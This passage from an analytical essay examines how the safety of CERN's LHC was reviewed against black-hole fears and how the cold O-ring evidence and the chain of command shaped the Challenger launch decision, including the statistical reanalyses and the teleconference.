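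Some of what CERN's scientists said in public also helps Johnson's case. In August 2008 John Ellis, a member of the second safety group, gave a talk to provide colleagues with "ammunition" for arguments with the public. He said he worried more about whether the LHC was safe from humanity than the other way round. He also said that the best answer to the critics was to get the machine running, and that "within a few weeks time" everyone would know that the safety group was right. He must have known that this was wrong, because in his group's own worst case a trapped black hole would go unnoticed for thousands of years.

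In the reviewers' defence, hardly anyone without a stake in the LHC could have done the work. A useful reviewer had to understand particle collisions, gravity in extra dimensions and the insides of dead stars, and nearly everyone who understood particle collisions used CERN or hoped to. Rössler had no stake in the LHC, and he got the physics wrong. Having an interest in the result also doesn't make a reviewer's calculation wrong. Giddings and Mangano published their calculations in full, so Plaga and anyone else with the training could check them for errors, as Plaga did.

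Astrophysicists who study white dwarfs had the right training to check the paper and less to gain, because their work doesn't depend on the LHC. Giddings and Mangano thanked several of them for advice. CERN could have paid a few to look for flaws in the paper before it came out, and promised to publish whatever they found. The journal's referees came closest to an independent review, since they did not answer to Giddings and Mangano, but referees usually judge whether a paper is good enough to publish, which is easier than judging whether the collider is safe.

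CERN also collected endorsements from physicists' societies in three countries and from several famous scientists. These add less than their number suggests, because nearly everyone was endorsing the same calculation and would have shared any mistake in it. Some of the scientists had apparently not absorbed the calculation. Hawking said that stronger collisions happen in the atmosphere millions of times a day and nothing terrible follows, and the astrophysicist Edward Kolb said that cosmic rays had not made a black hole that swallowed the Moon. Giddings and Mangano had written their paper because those arguments do not work for neutral black holes.

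### Who could have stopped it

CERN's director-general runs the laboratory from day to day and could have postponed the collider's start. He answered to the Council, where each of the 20 member states had one vote and a simple majority settled most questions. The Scientific Policy Committee could only advise. Regulators in France and Switzerland had reviewed ordinary hazards such as the block that absorbs the used beam, but no outside agency was responsible for judging whether a collider might destroy the Earth.

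That left the courts. Johnson followed the cases until late 2009:

- **Switzerland.** A court dismissed a suit in 2008 because treaties give CERN immunity there.
- **European Court of Human Rights.** In August 2008 it refused an urgent request to halt the start, in a short email without reasons.
- **Hawaii.** Walter Wagner, whose letter about Brookhaven had appeared in *Scientific American*, and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped to pay for the LHC. They wanted an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 because American involvement was too small to bring the project under that law.
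- **Germany.** A plaintiff tried to make the German government use its membership of CERN to prevent full-power operation. She lost in the lower courts and took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

The Swiss and American courts ruled on jurisdiction, not on whether the LHC was safe. In the American ruling, Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". An American appeals court upheld her decision in 2010 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The European court gave no reasons for its refusal, so the refusal cannot count as a finding on safety either.

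The German Constitutional Court came closest to considering the merits. In February 2010 it declined to hear the complaint because the plaintiff had not explained coherently how the damage would come about, and it held that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. This put the burden of proof on the plaintiff, and the court did not assess whether the white-dwarf argument was sound.

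### How much the start date mattered

CERN planned to send the first beams around the ring on 10 September 2008. That date does not seem to have rushed the main calculation much, since the first safety report was five years old by then and Giddings and Mangano had nine months for their analysis.

CERN kept the new paper within its own review process until June, which left outsiders less than 12 weeks to check almost 90 pages of difficult physics before the collider started. Plaga's check took seven of those weeks. Giddings and Mangano published a hurried reply to him less than two weeks before the start and put off part of the explanation. CERN could have published the paper in the spring, while its committee was still reading it, without delaying the start.

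The collider had no natural deadline, and a few more months would have been a small addition to a project that CERN had begun planning in the early 1980s. But thousands of people were waiting, the running costs were high, and it is hard to say what would have satisfied the remaining critics. The critics got the extra time anyway, because the collider broke down before it had produced any collisions.

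### The accident of 19 September 2008

The LHC steers its beams with superconducting magnets, which work only when liquid helium keeps them within two degrees of absolute zero. Nine days after the first beams, engineers were testing the magnets when a faulty connection between two of them gave way. The current formed an electric arc that burned through the helium container. The helium boiled, expanded and burst into the tunnel.

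In their safety analysis, CERN's engineers had put the worst credible leak at about 2 kilograms of helium per second and chosen relief valves to match. The task force that investigated the accident estimated the real flow at about 20 kilograms per second. The valves could not let the gas out fast enough, and the pressure tore part of the machine out of its anchors in the concrete floor.

This was an ordinary engineering problem with familiar materials, yet the worst-case analysis was wrong by a factor of ten. Other people had done the black-hole calculation, so the accident is not evidence that it was also wrong, but it shows how large a mistake a very capable organisation can make. If the calculated growth times for black holes inside white dwarfs were ten times too short, the five- and six-dimensional cases would hardly change. In seven dimensions, the longest time would rise from 80 million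 to 800 million years, which would rule out the four younger stars as evidence and leave the four older ones.

Repairs took over a year. CERN had particles moving through part of the ring again in November 2009, but decided to run at no more than half the designed energy at first because it did not yet trust the magnets. The result was close to the gradual increase that Plaga had requested because of his concerns about black holes.

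## The evidence on cold O-rings before the Challenger launch

For more than four years before the launch, engineers had been finding damage to the part that destroyed Challenger, whereas nobody at Trinity or the colliders had seen any early sign of the disaster that critics feared. The shuttle's two booster rockets parachuted into the sea after each launch, and NASA recovered them for reuse. By January 1986, engineers had inspected the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights. The other pair was lost at sea.

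Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, concluded that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right booster because the joint's design was faulty and too sensitive to several factors, including temperature.

### How the joint worked

Each booster was a stack of four steel cylinders packed with solid fuel. Workers joined the cylinders at the launch site instead of the factory, so engineers called the connections field joints. Each booster had three, so every flight had six.

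At each joint, the bottom rim of one cylinder (the tang) slid into a slot in the top rim of the cylinder below (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, sat in grooves around the joint and closed the gap between the metal surfaces. The primary ring was nearer the fuel, and the secondary ring was a backup. Putty on the inside was supposed to keep hot gas away from both.

Thiokol's designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty outward, which would compress the air in front of it and force the primary ring into the gap. They also expected the pressure to close the joint more tightly. In 1977 Thiokol tested this by filling a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, but the tang and clevis bent apart instead, which engineers called "joint rotation".

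The Commission estimated that rotation of the joint that failed could widen the gap by about 0.7 millimetres at the primary ring and 0.4 millimetres at the secondary. The movement was over within 0.6 seconds of ignition, so a ring that had been compressed in its groove for weeks had to spring back fast enough to stay in contact with the metal.

Cold rubber springs back slowly. In the Commission's tests, a compressed ring at 75°F (24°C) recovered five times as fast as one at 30°F (−1°C). Gas pressure could still push a slow ring into place, but only if the gas got behind it. A ring squeezed so hard that it filled its groove left no room for the gas, and a cold ring kept that squeezed shape for longer.

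### Damage on seven flights

Engineers found two main kinds of damage. Erosion occurred when hot gas burned away part of a ring. Blow-by occurred when gas got past the primary ring before it sealed, leaving soot behind the ring. Blow-by was more alarming because it meant the primary ring had briefly failed, and because gas streaming around a ring eroded it much faster.

Seven of the 23 flights had damage in the field joints, according to the Commission's records:

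| Launch | Joint temperature | Damage in the field joints |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion in one joint |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in one joint |
| April 1984 | 63°F | Signs of heat on one ring |
| August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion in one joint |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion and blow-by in two joints, heat on one secondary ring |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by in two joints, no erosion |
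| 12 January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in one joint |

No cause is obvious from the record in this order. The deepest erosion, 1.3 millimetres, occurred on a mild day in 1981. The damage also appeared in different joints and at different points on the circumference.

The leak test was one suspected cause of the O-ring damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. In 1984 they raised the test pressure for the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch (psi), because the putty could hide a leak at lower pressures. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas came through them in narrow jets. The Commission wrote that more than half the flights after this change had damaged field joints, but its list shows 6 out of 15.

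NASA relied on a safety analysis to keep flying. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode an O-ring by at most 2.3 millimetres. In a laboratory test, a ring with 2.4 millimetres missing still held against about three times the motor's pressure. The margin was only 0.1 millimetres, and the calculation assumed that the ring had already sealed.

In April 1985 a primary ring failed to seal in a nozzle joint, which had a different design from the field joints. The ring eroded by 4.3 millimetres, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring behind it eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later explained that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed. He and his colleagues concluded that the joint's leak test, at 100 psi, had missed a badly seated ring, and they raised the test pressure there as well. This was a plausible fix for badly seated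 rings, but it did nothing for a ring that passed its leak test and then moved too slowly at ignition.

### The January 1985 flight and the rubber tests

The shuttle launched on 24 January 1985 after an exceptional cold spell in Florida. The air had warmed to 64°F by launch time, but Thiokol calculated that the rings were still at 53°F (12°C). During the launch, gas got past the primary ring in two field joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the Commission that the grease between the rings was black "just like coal".

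Two weeks later Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable".

Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson then tested how quickly the rubber recovered its shape. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Hoeker and Young, with Boisjoly, 2002) describes the experiment and is partly Boisjoly's defence of himself. Thompson squeezed a ring by 1 millimetre between two steel plates and then drew the plates 0.76 millimetres apart, somewhat more slowly than a real joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when he stopped the test.

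The plate test was good evidence that cold made the rings slower, but it could not show at what temperature they would be too slow to seal. The plates had no hot gas between them, so Thompson measured only the rubber's ability to spring back on its own, without the gas pressure that would push on it in a motor. If springing back were all that mattered, rings at 75°F should have failed on most flights. Thiokol had also fired four motors on the ground with rings at about 47 to 50°F, and the field joints were undamaged.

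### What Thiokol presented on 27 January

Forecasters expected an air temperature of 26 to 29°F (about −2°C) at launch on the morning of 28 January 1986, after an overnight low that might reach 18°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers prepared 13 charts and discussed them with NASA in a teleconference, which lasted three hours according to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989). The engineers recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Thiokol's managers supported them at first but reversed the recommendation after NASA objected.

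The charts listed past damage, showed how erosion of the primary ring affected the secondary, and gave the forecast. One chart, a history of O-ring temperatures, covered four motors fired on the ground but only two flights, one in January 1985 at 53°F and one in October 1985 at 75°F. No chart compared damage with temperature across all the flights.

This left the recommendation open to challenge. The 53°F limit was simply the temperature of the coldest previous flight, which had returned safely. Thiokol's own chart also included ground-test motors whose O-rings had held at slightly lower temperatures.

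The October flight weakened the engineers' case the most. It had blow-by at 75°F, while the January flight had it at 53°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the problem. Boisjoly answered that the blow-by looked very different on the two flights. In January the soot was jet black and covered an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of the other. In October it was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees, which suggested that much less gas had got through.

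The objection was also logically weak. Damage on warm flights did not show that cold was safe, just as lung cancer in people who have never smoked does not show that smoking is safe. To find out whether cold raised the risk, one had to compare how often the rings were damaged on cold and warm flights, which required counting the flights without damage as well.

### The missing flights

After the accident, the Commission drew two plots of the flight record. One showed only the flights with damage, and their temperatures (53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F) were so spread out that they hardly suggested a trend. The other added the 16 flights without damage, which all took place between 66 and 81°F.

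Including the undamaged flights makes the link between cold and damage clear. The four coldest flights all had damage, compared with 3 of the other 19. If the seven damaged flights were randomly distributed among the 23, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be 1 in 253. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because anyone choosing the temperature cutoff has already seen the data, and the engineers suspected several other possible causes besides temperature.

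Among the 15 flights leak-tested at 200 psi, all four of the coldest had O-ring damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warmer ones. The higher test pressure is the obvious rival explanation, because all four cold flights came after the increase. It may well have made damage more common, but it does not explain why the cold flights had damage so much more often than warm flights tested at the same pressure.

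### The 1989 reanalysis

Dalal and two fellow statisticians used the same 23 flights to estimate what anyone could have predicted for the Challenger launch. Each flight had six primary O-rings in its field joints, and nine of the 138 had shown erosion, blow-by or heating.

They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event depends on something measurable. A straight line through the data would eventually predict chances below 0% or above 100%, so the method fits the line to the logarithm of the odds instead. If p is the chance of damage to one ring and t is its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is

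log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × t

The minus sign means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. Each degree of cooling raises the odds by about 12%, and ten degrees roughly triples them. For Challenger, with t at 31°F, the right-hand side comes to about 1.5. The odds of damage are then about 4.5 to 1, so p is 82%. The same sum at other temperatures gives:

| Ring temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
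|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

The model assumes that damage to each of the six rings on a flight was independent of damage to the others. This is doubtful because the rings shared the same weather, putty and leak test, and two rings were damaged on each of two flights. Dalal and colleagues also fitted a cruder model of whether a flight had any damage, which avoids this problem, and again found strong evidence of a temperature effect.

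All seven flights with damaged O-rings had landed safely. A catastrophe required gas to get past the primary ring and then the secondary ring. Allowing for this, Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure in a field joint at 31°F. Waiting until the rings were at 60°F would have lowered their estimate to about 2%.

These figures are much less certain than the ones for damage. Before Challenger, blow-by had occurred in the field joints on only two flights, and heat had reached a secondary ring there once. No secondary ring had ever failed, so the estimate of its chance of failing had to rest largely on judgement. Even on a warmer day, the estimated 2% risk would mean losing one shuttle in every 50 launches to this joint alone. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reported that NASA had resisted this kind of probability estimate.

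### Predicting 22 degrees below the coldest flight

All the flights in the data took place at temperatures between 53 and 81°F. A prediction for 31°F reaches 22 degrees below the coldest of them, and the data span only 28 degrees. A different curve might fit the flights about as well but give another answer at 31°F, and the flight record could not show which was right. For example, the risk might level off below 50°F, or the rubber might stiffen so much at some point that every ring failed.

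The January 1985 flight also strongly influences the fitted line, but the pattern does not depend on it alone. The three coldest of the other 22 flights all had damage, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 77.

What engineers knew about rubber makes the extrapolation more believable. Rubber springs back more slowly as it cools, and Thompson had measured this down to 50°F, so there was no good reason to expect a joint at 31°F to do better than one at 53°F. Someone who completely distrusted the curve could still have used the rate at 53°F, roughly one ring in four, as a cautious minimum.

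Investigators supplied much of the missing evidence within months of the accident. They built small rigs that imitated the opening joint and the rising pressure, and tested them at various temperatures. With an initial gap of 0.1 millimetres, about the average the Commission estimated for the failed joint, the rings did not seal at 25°F, were unreliable at 40 to 50°F, and sealed consistently only from 55°F. With a gap of 0.5 millimetres, they usually sealed even at 25°F. Temperature therefore mattered a great deal, but the size of the initial gap, which the statistical model had left out, mattered about as much.

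The tests also cast doubt on one of the engineers' own remedies, which shows that even the people most worried about the joint did not fully understand it. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Thompson had recommended thicker shims (thin metal spacers that tightened the joint) and fatter O-rings, because he thought that squeezing the rings harder would reduce blow-by. Robison and colleagues say that Thiokol added the shims but not the fatter rings. In the later tests, the rings that failed in the cold were the tightly squeezed ones. The shims did not necessarily cause the accident, because the gap also depended on how the used steel cases had changed shape.

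Nobody can check the prediction of about five damaged rings against Challenger itself, because one joint failed and the Commission could not tell what had happened in the other five. The temperature is also uncertain. The Commission put the coldest part of the failed joint at 28°F, give or take 5 degrees, while a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (1986) cites a Thiokol calculation of 16°F. The joint could have been that cold partly because the liquid hydrogen in the shuttle's fuel tank had drawn heat out of the booster overnight.

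### Were the charts to blame?

In his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a specialist in data graphics, argued that the engineers had the right theory about cold but presented their case badly, never showing the evidence for it. He drew the plot he thought they should have made, with each flight's temperature and damage score. The cold January 1985 flight scored 11 and the warm October 1985 flight scored 4, so the October flight no longer looked like a counterexample. With such a plot, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

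AskTog's *Tog on Software Design* made the claim even stronger, saying that the slide "would have saved the astronauts".

Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn this plot because they knew the ring temperatures for only two flights, the two on their chart. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at every launch, along with other data that might help explain the damage, and had received none of it. This is a strong answer to Tufte, who wrote as if the engineers had the temperatures and failed to use them.

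Air temperatures alone might have been misleading. The air was 64°F at the January 1985 launch, which had the worst O-ring damage, so a plot of air temperatures would have placed that flight close to the undamaged ones. Working out how cold the rings were required knowing how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather. Robison and colleagues accuse Tufte of mixing air and O-ring temperatures, but this is hard to judge because the Commission labels its figures as calculated joint temperatures in one place and treats them as air temperatures in another.

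They also say that Tufte scored the wrong thing. His scale added up erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers feared that a cold ring might not seal at all. The blackened grease was better evidence of that danger than a total damage score. The disagreement on this point matters less than either side suggests, because the January 1985 flight was the worst by both measures.

According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers argued that Challenger should not fly so far outside the conditions in which the boosters had flown before. They did not claim to have proved that cold caused blow-by. They thought that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during a redesign, and the engineers saw no point in repeating that argument. The limit of 53°F was the coldest temperature at which the boosters had flown, so it looked arbitrary to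 anyone who took it for the temperature at which O-rings start to fail.

I find this persuasive as an account of their reasoning, but it does not fully justify the charts. Robison and colleagues write that nobody needed a scatterplot to see the danger, but the people at NASA evidently did not see it, and a comparison with the undamaged flights could have answered the objection about the warm flight. It is impossible to know whether a better chart would have stopped the launch. The managers might have overruled it too, as they did a plain written recommendation from the people who knew the joint best.

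### What the engineers could have shown that evening

They could have made a rough version of the missing comparison using only launch dates and damage records, assuming that the inspection results from the 12 January flight had already reached Utah. Three of the 23 inspected flights had launched in January or February, and all three had damaged field joints. Four of the other 20 did. The month is only a rough guide to O-ring temperature, and three flights are very few. Still, the comparison would have made the October flight look like one of several warm-weather exceptions instead of half the evidence.

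If NASA had supplied calculated ring temperatures for the earlier flights, the engineers could have counted the damaged flights at each temperature by hand, without using logistic regression, and seen that all four of the coldest flights had damage. They could also have charted Thompson's result beside the joint's movement, showing that at 50°F the rubber did not regain contact within ten minutes, while the joint opened in 0.6 seconds.

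The boosters' certification was of limited help because its temperature limit has been read in two ways. Robison and colleagues say that the certification went down only to 40°F, and the forecast was well below that. But the Commission applied a 40°F minimum to the average temperature of the fuel, which changes slowly and was still 57°F on launch morning. A manager could have cited that figure to argue that the booster was within its limits, even with the rings below freezing.

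A test at the forecast temperature would have taken longer than one night, but Thiokol could have built the rigs for it at any time after the January 1985 flight. The rigs that investigators built in 1986 used ordinary equipment. At the teleconference, the engineers could show that the risk was higher than on a normal launch, but neither they nor NASA could show whether the joint would hold at 29°F, because nobody had ever fired a booster with its rings anywhere near that cold.

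## Who could have delayed the Challenger launch

Thiokol's engineers could not stop a launch themselves, but many people above them could. NASA approved each flight through a chain of reviews, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident set out in its report:

- Level IV: each contractor certified in writing that its parts were ready. Joseph Kilminster, a vice president, signed for Thiokol.
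- Level III: NASA's project managers reviewed those parts. Mulloy answered for the boosters, and Stanley Reinartz, his superior, ran Marshall's shuttle office.
- Level II: Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, collected the certifications.
- Level I: Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

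A manager at any level could hold up the flight by refusing to certify his part of it. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch, and senior officials encouraged people to report new problems until liftoff. NASA followed this procedure for Challenger, and Moore held his review on 15 January 1986. The reviews produced several inches of paper, none of which mentioned the O-ring problem.

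### A launch constraint that never stopped a launch

Mulloy responded to the nozzle-joint failure of April 1985 by placing a "launch constraint" on the shuttle that July. The constraint did allow flights, but Mulloy told the Commission that somebody had to explain at each readiness review why it was still acceptable to fly. He could also waive the constraint himself, and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger.

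The constraint applied to the nozzle joint but not the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion calculation had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other too. He answered that the nozzle failure was new and blamed the leak test.

Marshall was supposed to report launch constraints to Level II, but Aldrich and Moore did not know about the one on the O-rings. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although nobody had fixed it. When William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems off the list.

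On 23 January, five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake and that because of it the constraint did not come up in Challenger's reviews. The dates don't fit his explanation well, because those reviews took place on 9 and 15 January, before the 23 January entry. An earlier entry, from 18 December, recorded only that Thiokol had asked for the problem to be closed.

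Warnings also got shorter as they moved up the management chain. After the cold flight of January 1985, Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern. The version that reached Level I was a single chart that did not mention temperature and listed the risk as acceptable, partly because of "redundancy". "Redundancy" meant the second O-ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting as a reliable backup in December 1982.

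### The teleconference

On 27 January NASA postponed that day's launch to 9:38 the next morning because of crosswinds. Early in the afternoon of the 27th, a manager at NASA's Marshall center first raised the question of the forecast cold, asking a Thiokol colleague whether it worried the company. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, gathered the engineers in Utah and then phoned Allan McDonald, who represented the company's booster project at the launch site in Florida. McDonald told him this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management decision.

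The two sides held a short call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but Reinartz thought it was only raising questions that needed discussion. Lovingood advised him to alert Aldrich. Reinartz did not, and later confirmed to the Commission that this was his own decision.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he would not launch over the contractor's objection. If the call had ended there, Challenger would almost certainly not have launched the next morning.

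But Hardy also said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. In his own testimony, he gave the words as "somewhat appalled" and said he had been referring to how Thiokol interpreted some of the data. Mulloy argued that NASA had already accepted flying with only one dependable O-ring, and that nothing in Thiokol's charts was a reason to change that. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Others quoted him as asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He agreed he might have used some of those words, but believed only the people with him in Florida had heard them.

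At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's people talked privately for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly went through his photographs of the soot, but each gave up when he saw that he was not persuading the managers. Boisjoly recalled that Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager made the final decision. Boisjoly said that nobody polled the engineers and that none of them spoke in favour of launching. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the facts that ended in a judgement call.

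The four managers gave two main reasons for changing their minds, both of them weak:

- An O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal. Thiokol had tested a ring with a cut 3.2 millimetres deep, but the worst erosion of a field joint in flight was 1.3 millimetres, so the ratio was really about 2.4. Nor did this answer the engineers' main fear, that a cold ring might not seal at all.
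- If the primary ring failed, the secondary was in position to seal. NASA's own list of critical parts said that nobody could rely on this once the joint had opened.

Kilminster returned to the call at about 11:00 and read a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA participants had not heard the private discussion, so they could not know how strongly Boisjoly and Thompson had argued against launching, but they knew that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation in half an hour without any new test.

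McDonald said that he refused to sign the recommendation, and Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Mulloy testified that he knew of nobody asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster normally signed such papers. Accounts of McDonald's part in the call also differ. Mulloy and Hardy remembered him urging Kilminster, just before the break, to consider that the secondary ring was in position to seal, which Hardy took as support for launching. McDonald said that he spent the break arguing for a delay. Both accounts could be true, because the people in Utah and Alabama could not hear what he said during the break.

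After the call, Allan McDonald tried again to stop the launch. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had flown the booster outside its tested range. He gave three reasons to cancel: the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and rough seas that were driving the booster recovery ships back towards shore. The two men told him that this was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

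### Where the information stopped

Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to tell him about the recovery ships. The ships were out of position, so NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes, but Aldrich decided to go ahead. Mulloy did not mention the argument about the O-rings that had just ended. He later told the Commission that it was a Level III matter that Level III had resolved, and that no written launch rule covered the temperature of the joints.

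At about 5 a.m. the two men told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was not in that chain of command.

| Person | Power to delay | What he knew before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Could withhold approval of the boosters or alert Aldrich | Both of Thiokol's recommendations |
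| Lucas | Outside the chain, but could object | That some at Thiokol had first wanted 53°F, and that the company now recommended launching |
| Aldrich | Led the Mission Management Team | Nothing about the dispute |
| Moore | Highest official in the chain | Nothing about the dispute |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Ran the launch | Nothing about the dispute |

Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, told Mulloy that he would at least mention it to the pilot if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation, and Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers were opposed. Both said this after seven people had died, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would have done that morning.

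The Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and that the Mission Management Team did not include one.

Between 7 and 9 a.m., the crew checking the launch pad for ice pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters. They measured about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, where the joint that failed was located. These readings were another warning, but the crew did not report them because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

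### Rockwell's warning about ice

NASA had left water running overnight to keep the pipes at the pad from freezing, and a thick layer of ice formed on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the winged part of the shuttle), feared the ice might hit the heat-resistant tiles. Its engineers could predict where falling ice would land, but not what the engines would do to it at ignition. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, was in California and told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought a launch was unsafe.

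Rockwell's warning about the ice was weaker by the time it reached Aldrich at the 9 a.m. meeting. Robert Glaysher of Rockwell remembered saying that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered hearing that Rockwell would not give "an unqualified go", but he also remembered that Glaysher did not ask him to stop the launch. NASA's engineers had calculated that the falling ice would miss the orbiter even in a stronger wind, and all three NASA managers Aldrich consulted recommended launching.

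The Commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous and NASA's decision "questionable". But the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that Rockwell had properly conveyed that it could not predict what the ice would do. The ice did not cause the accident, but it had made the route to the crew's emergency escape baskets slippery, and the committee thought this alone should have stopped the launch until somebody cleared the route.

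### How the burden of proof moved

At a normal readiness review, a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was safe. Boisjoly told the Commission that on 27 January "we were being put in a position to prove that we should not launch". Lund said that he and his colleagues had tried that night to prove that the motor would fail, but could not. He was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to fly, and it took him several days to realise that the roles had switched.

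Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the six field joints held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, though he knew colder was "away from goodness".

NASA did not formally change the burden of proof. Hardy had said he would not overrule Thiokol, so the company could have refused to recommend the launch without proving it unsafe. But its managers came to believe that they needed such proof to refuse, and both NASA's objections and the written rules encouraged this belief. Mulloy applied the boosters' 40°F minimum to the fuel instead of the joints, a reading that McDonald called "asinine". This left no minimum for the joints, so a launch at any joint temperature counted as normal until somebody made a case against it.

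The next morning, John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, told NASA that serious damage from the ice was unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen. The Commission wrote that NASA again seemed to require a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". This is plausible, because Boisjoly had warned his superiors in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed, a different kind of pressure that can also lead to a reversal.

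### How much the schedule mattered

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. The Commission found that even nine had strained the programme. The two training simulators could prepare crews for 12 to 15 flights a year at most. Challenger needed roughly 300 parts, and spares were so short that technicians took 45 of those parts from other orbiters. Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Investigators named fatigue as a major cause of a serious fuelling error on 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to lift off.

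Flights were also so close together that managers could not learn from one before approving the next. Moore held Challenger's final review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found more O-ring erosion.

Some of NASA's launch dates that spring depended on the alignment of the planets. The agency planned to launch two spacecraft towards Jupiter in May, one of them from Challenger, and missing the alignment would have meant waiting about a year.

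NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch three times and called it off once, on 27 January, because of crosswinds that were a much smaller danger than the O-rings. Crosswinds had a written limit, so nobody had to argue for that delay. Schedule pressure therefore can't have made every delay impossible, though it probably made it harder to delay for a reason that was not in the rules. Thiokol had also suggested at first that waiting until noon or the afternoon might be enough. Challenger lifted off at 11:38, two hours late, with its joints still very cold.

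After the accident, newspapers reported rumours that the White House had wanted the shuttle in orbit for President Reagan's State of the Union address on the evening of the launch, with a live link to the crew. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied under oath that any outsider had pressed them to launch. The people who would have arranged a live link told the Commission that no one had planned it. NASA did not schedule such broadcasts in the first 48 hours of a flight, and none of the three broadcasts planned for Challenger's flight had anything to do with the speech. No evidence for the rumour has emerged, although Reagan had appointed the Commission and people who had yielded to pressure would have had reason to hide it.

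The House Committee on Science and Technology looked for pressure over a longer period. It concluded that the goal of 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that Congress, the administration and the committee itself had helped create the pressure to meet it. This pressure could affect launches without any politician calling the launch site.

### Three explanations of the decision

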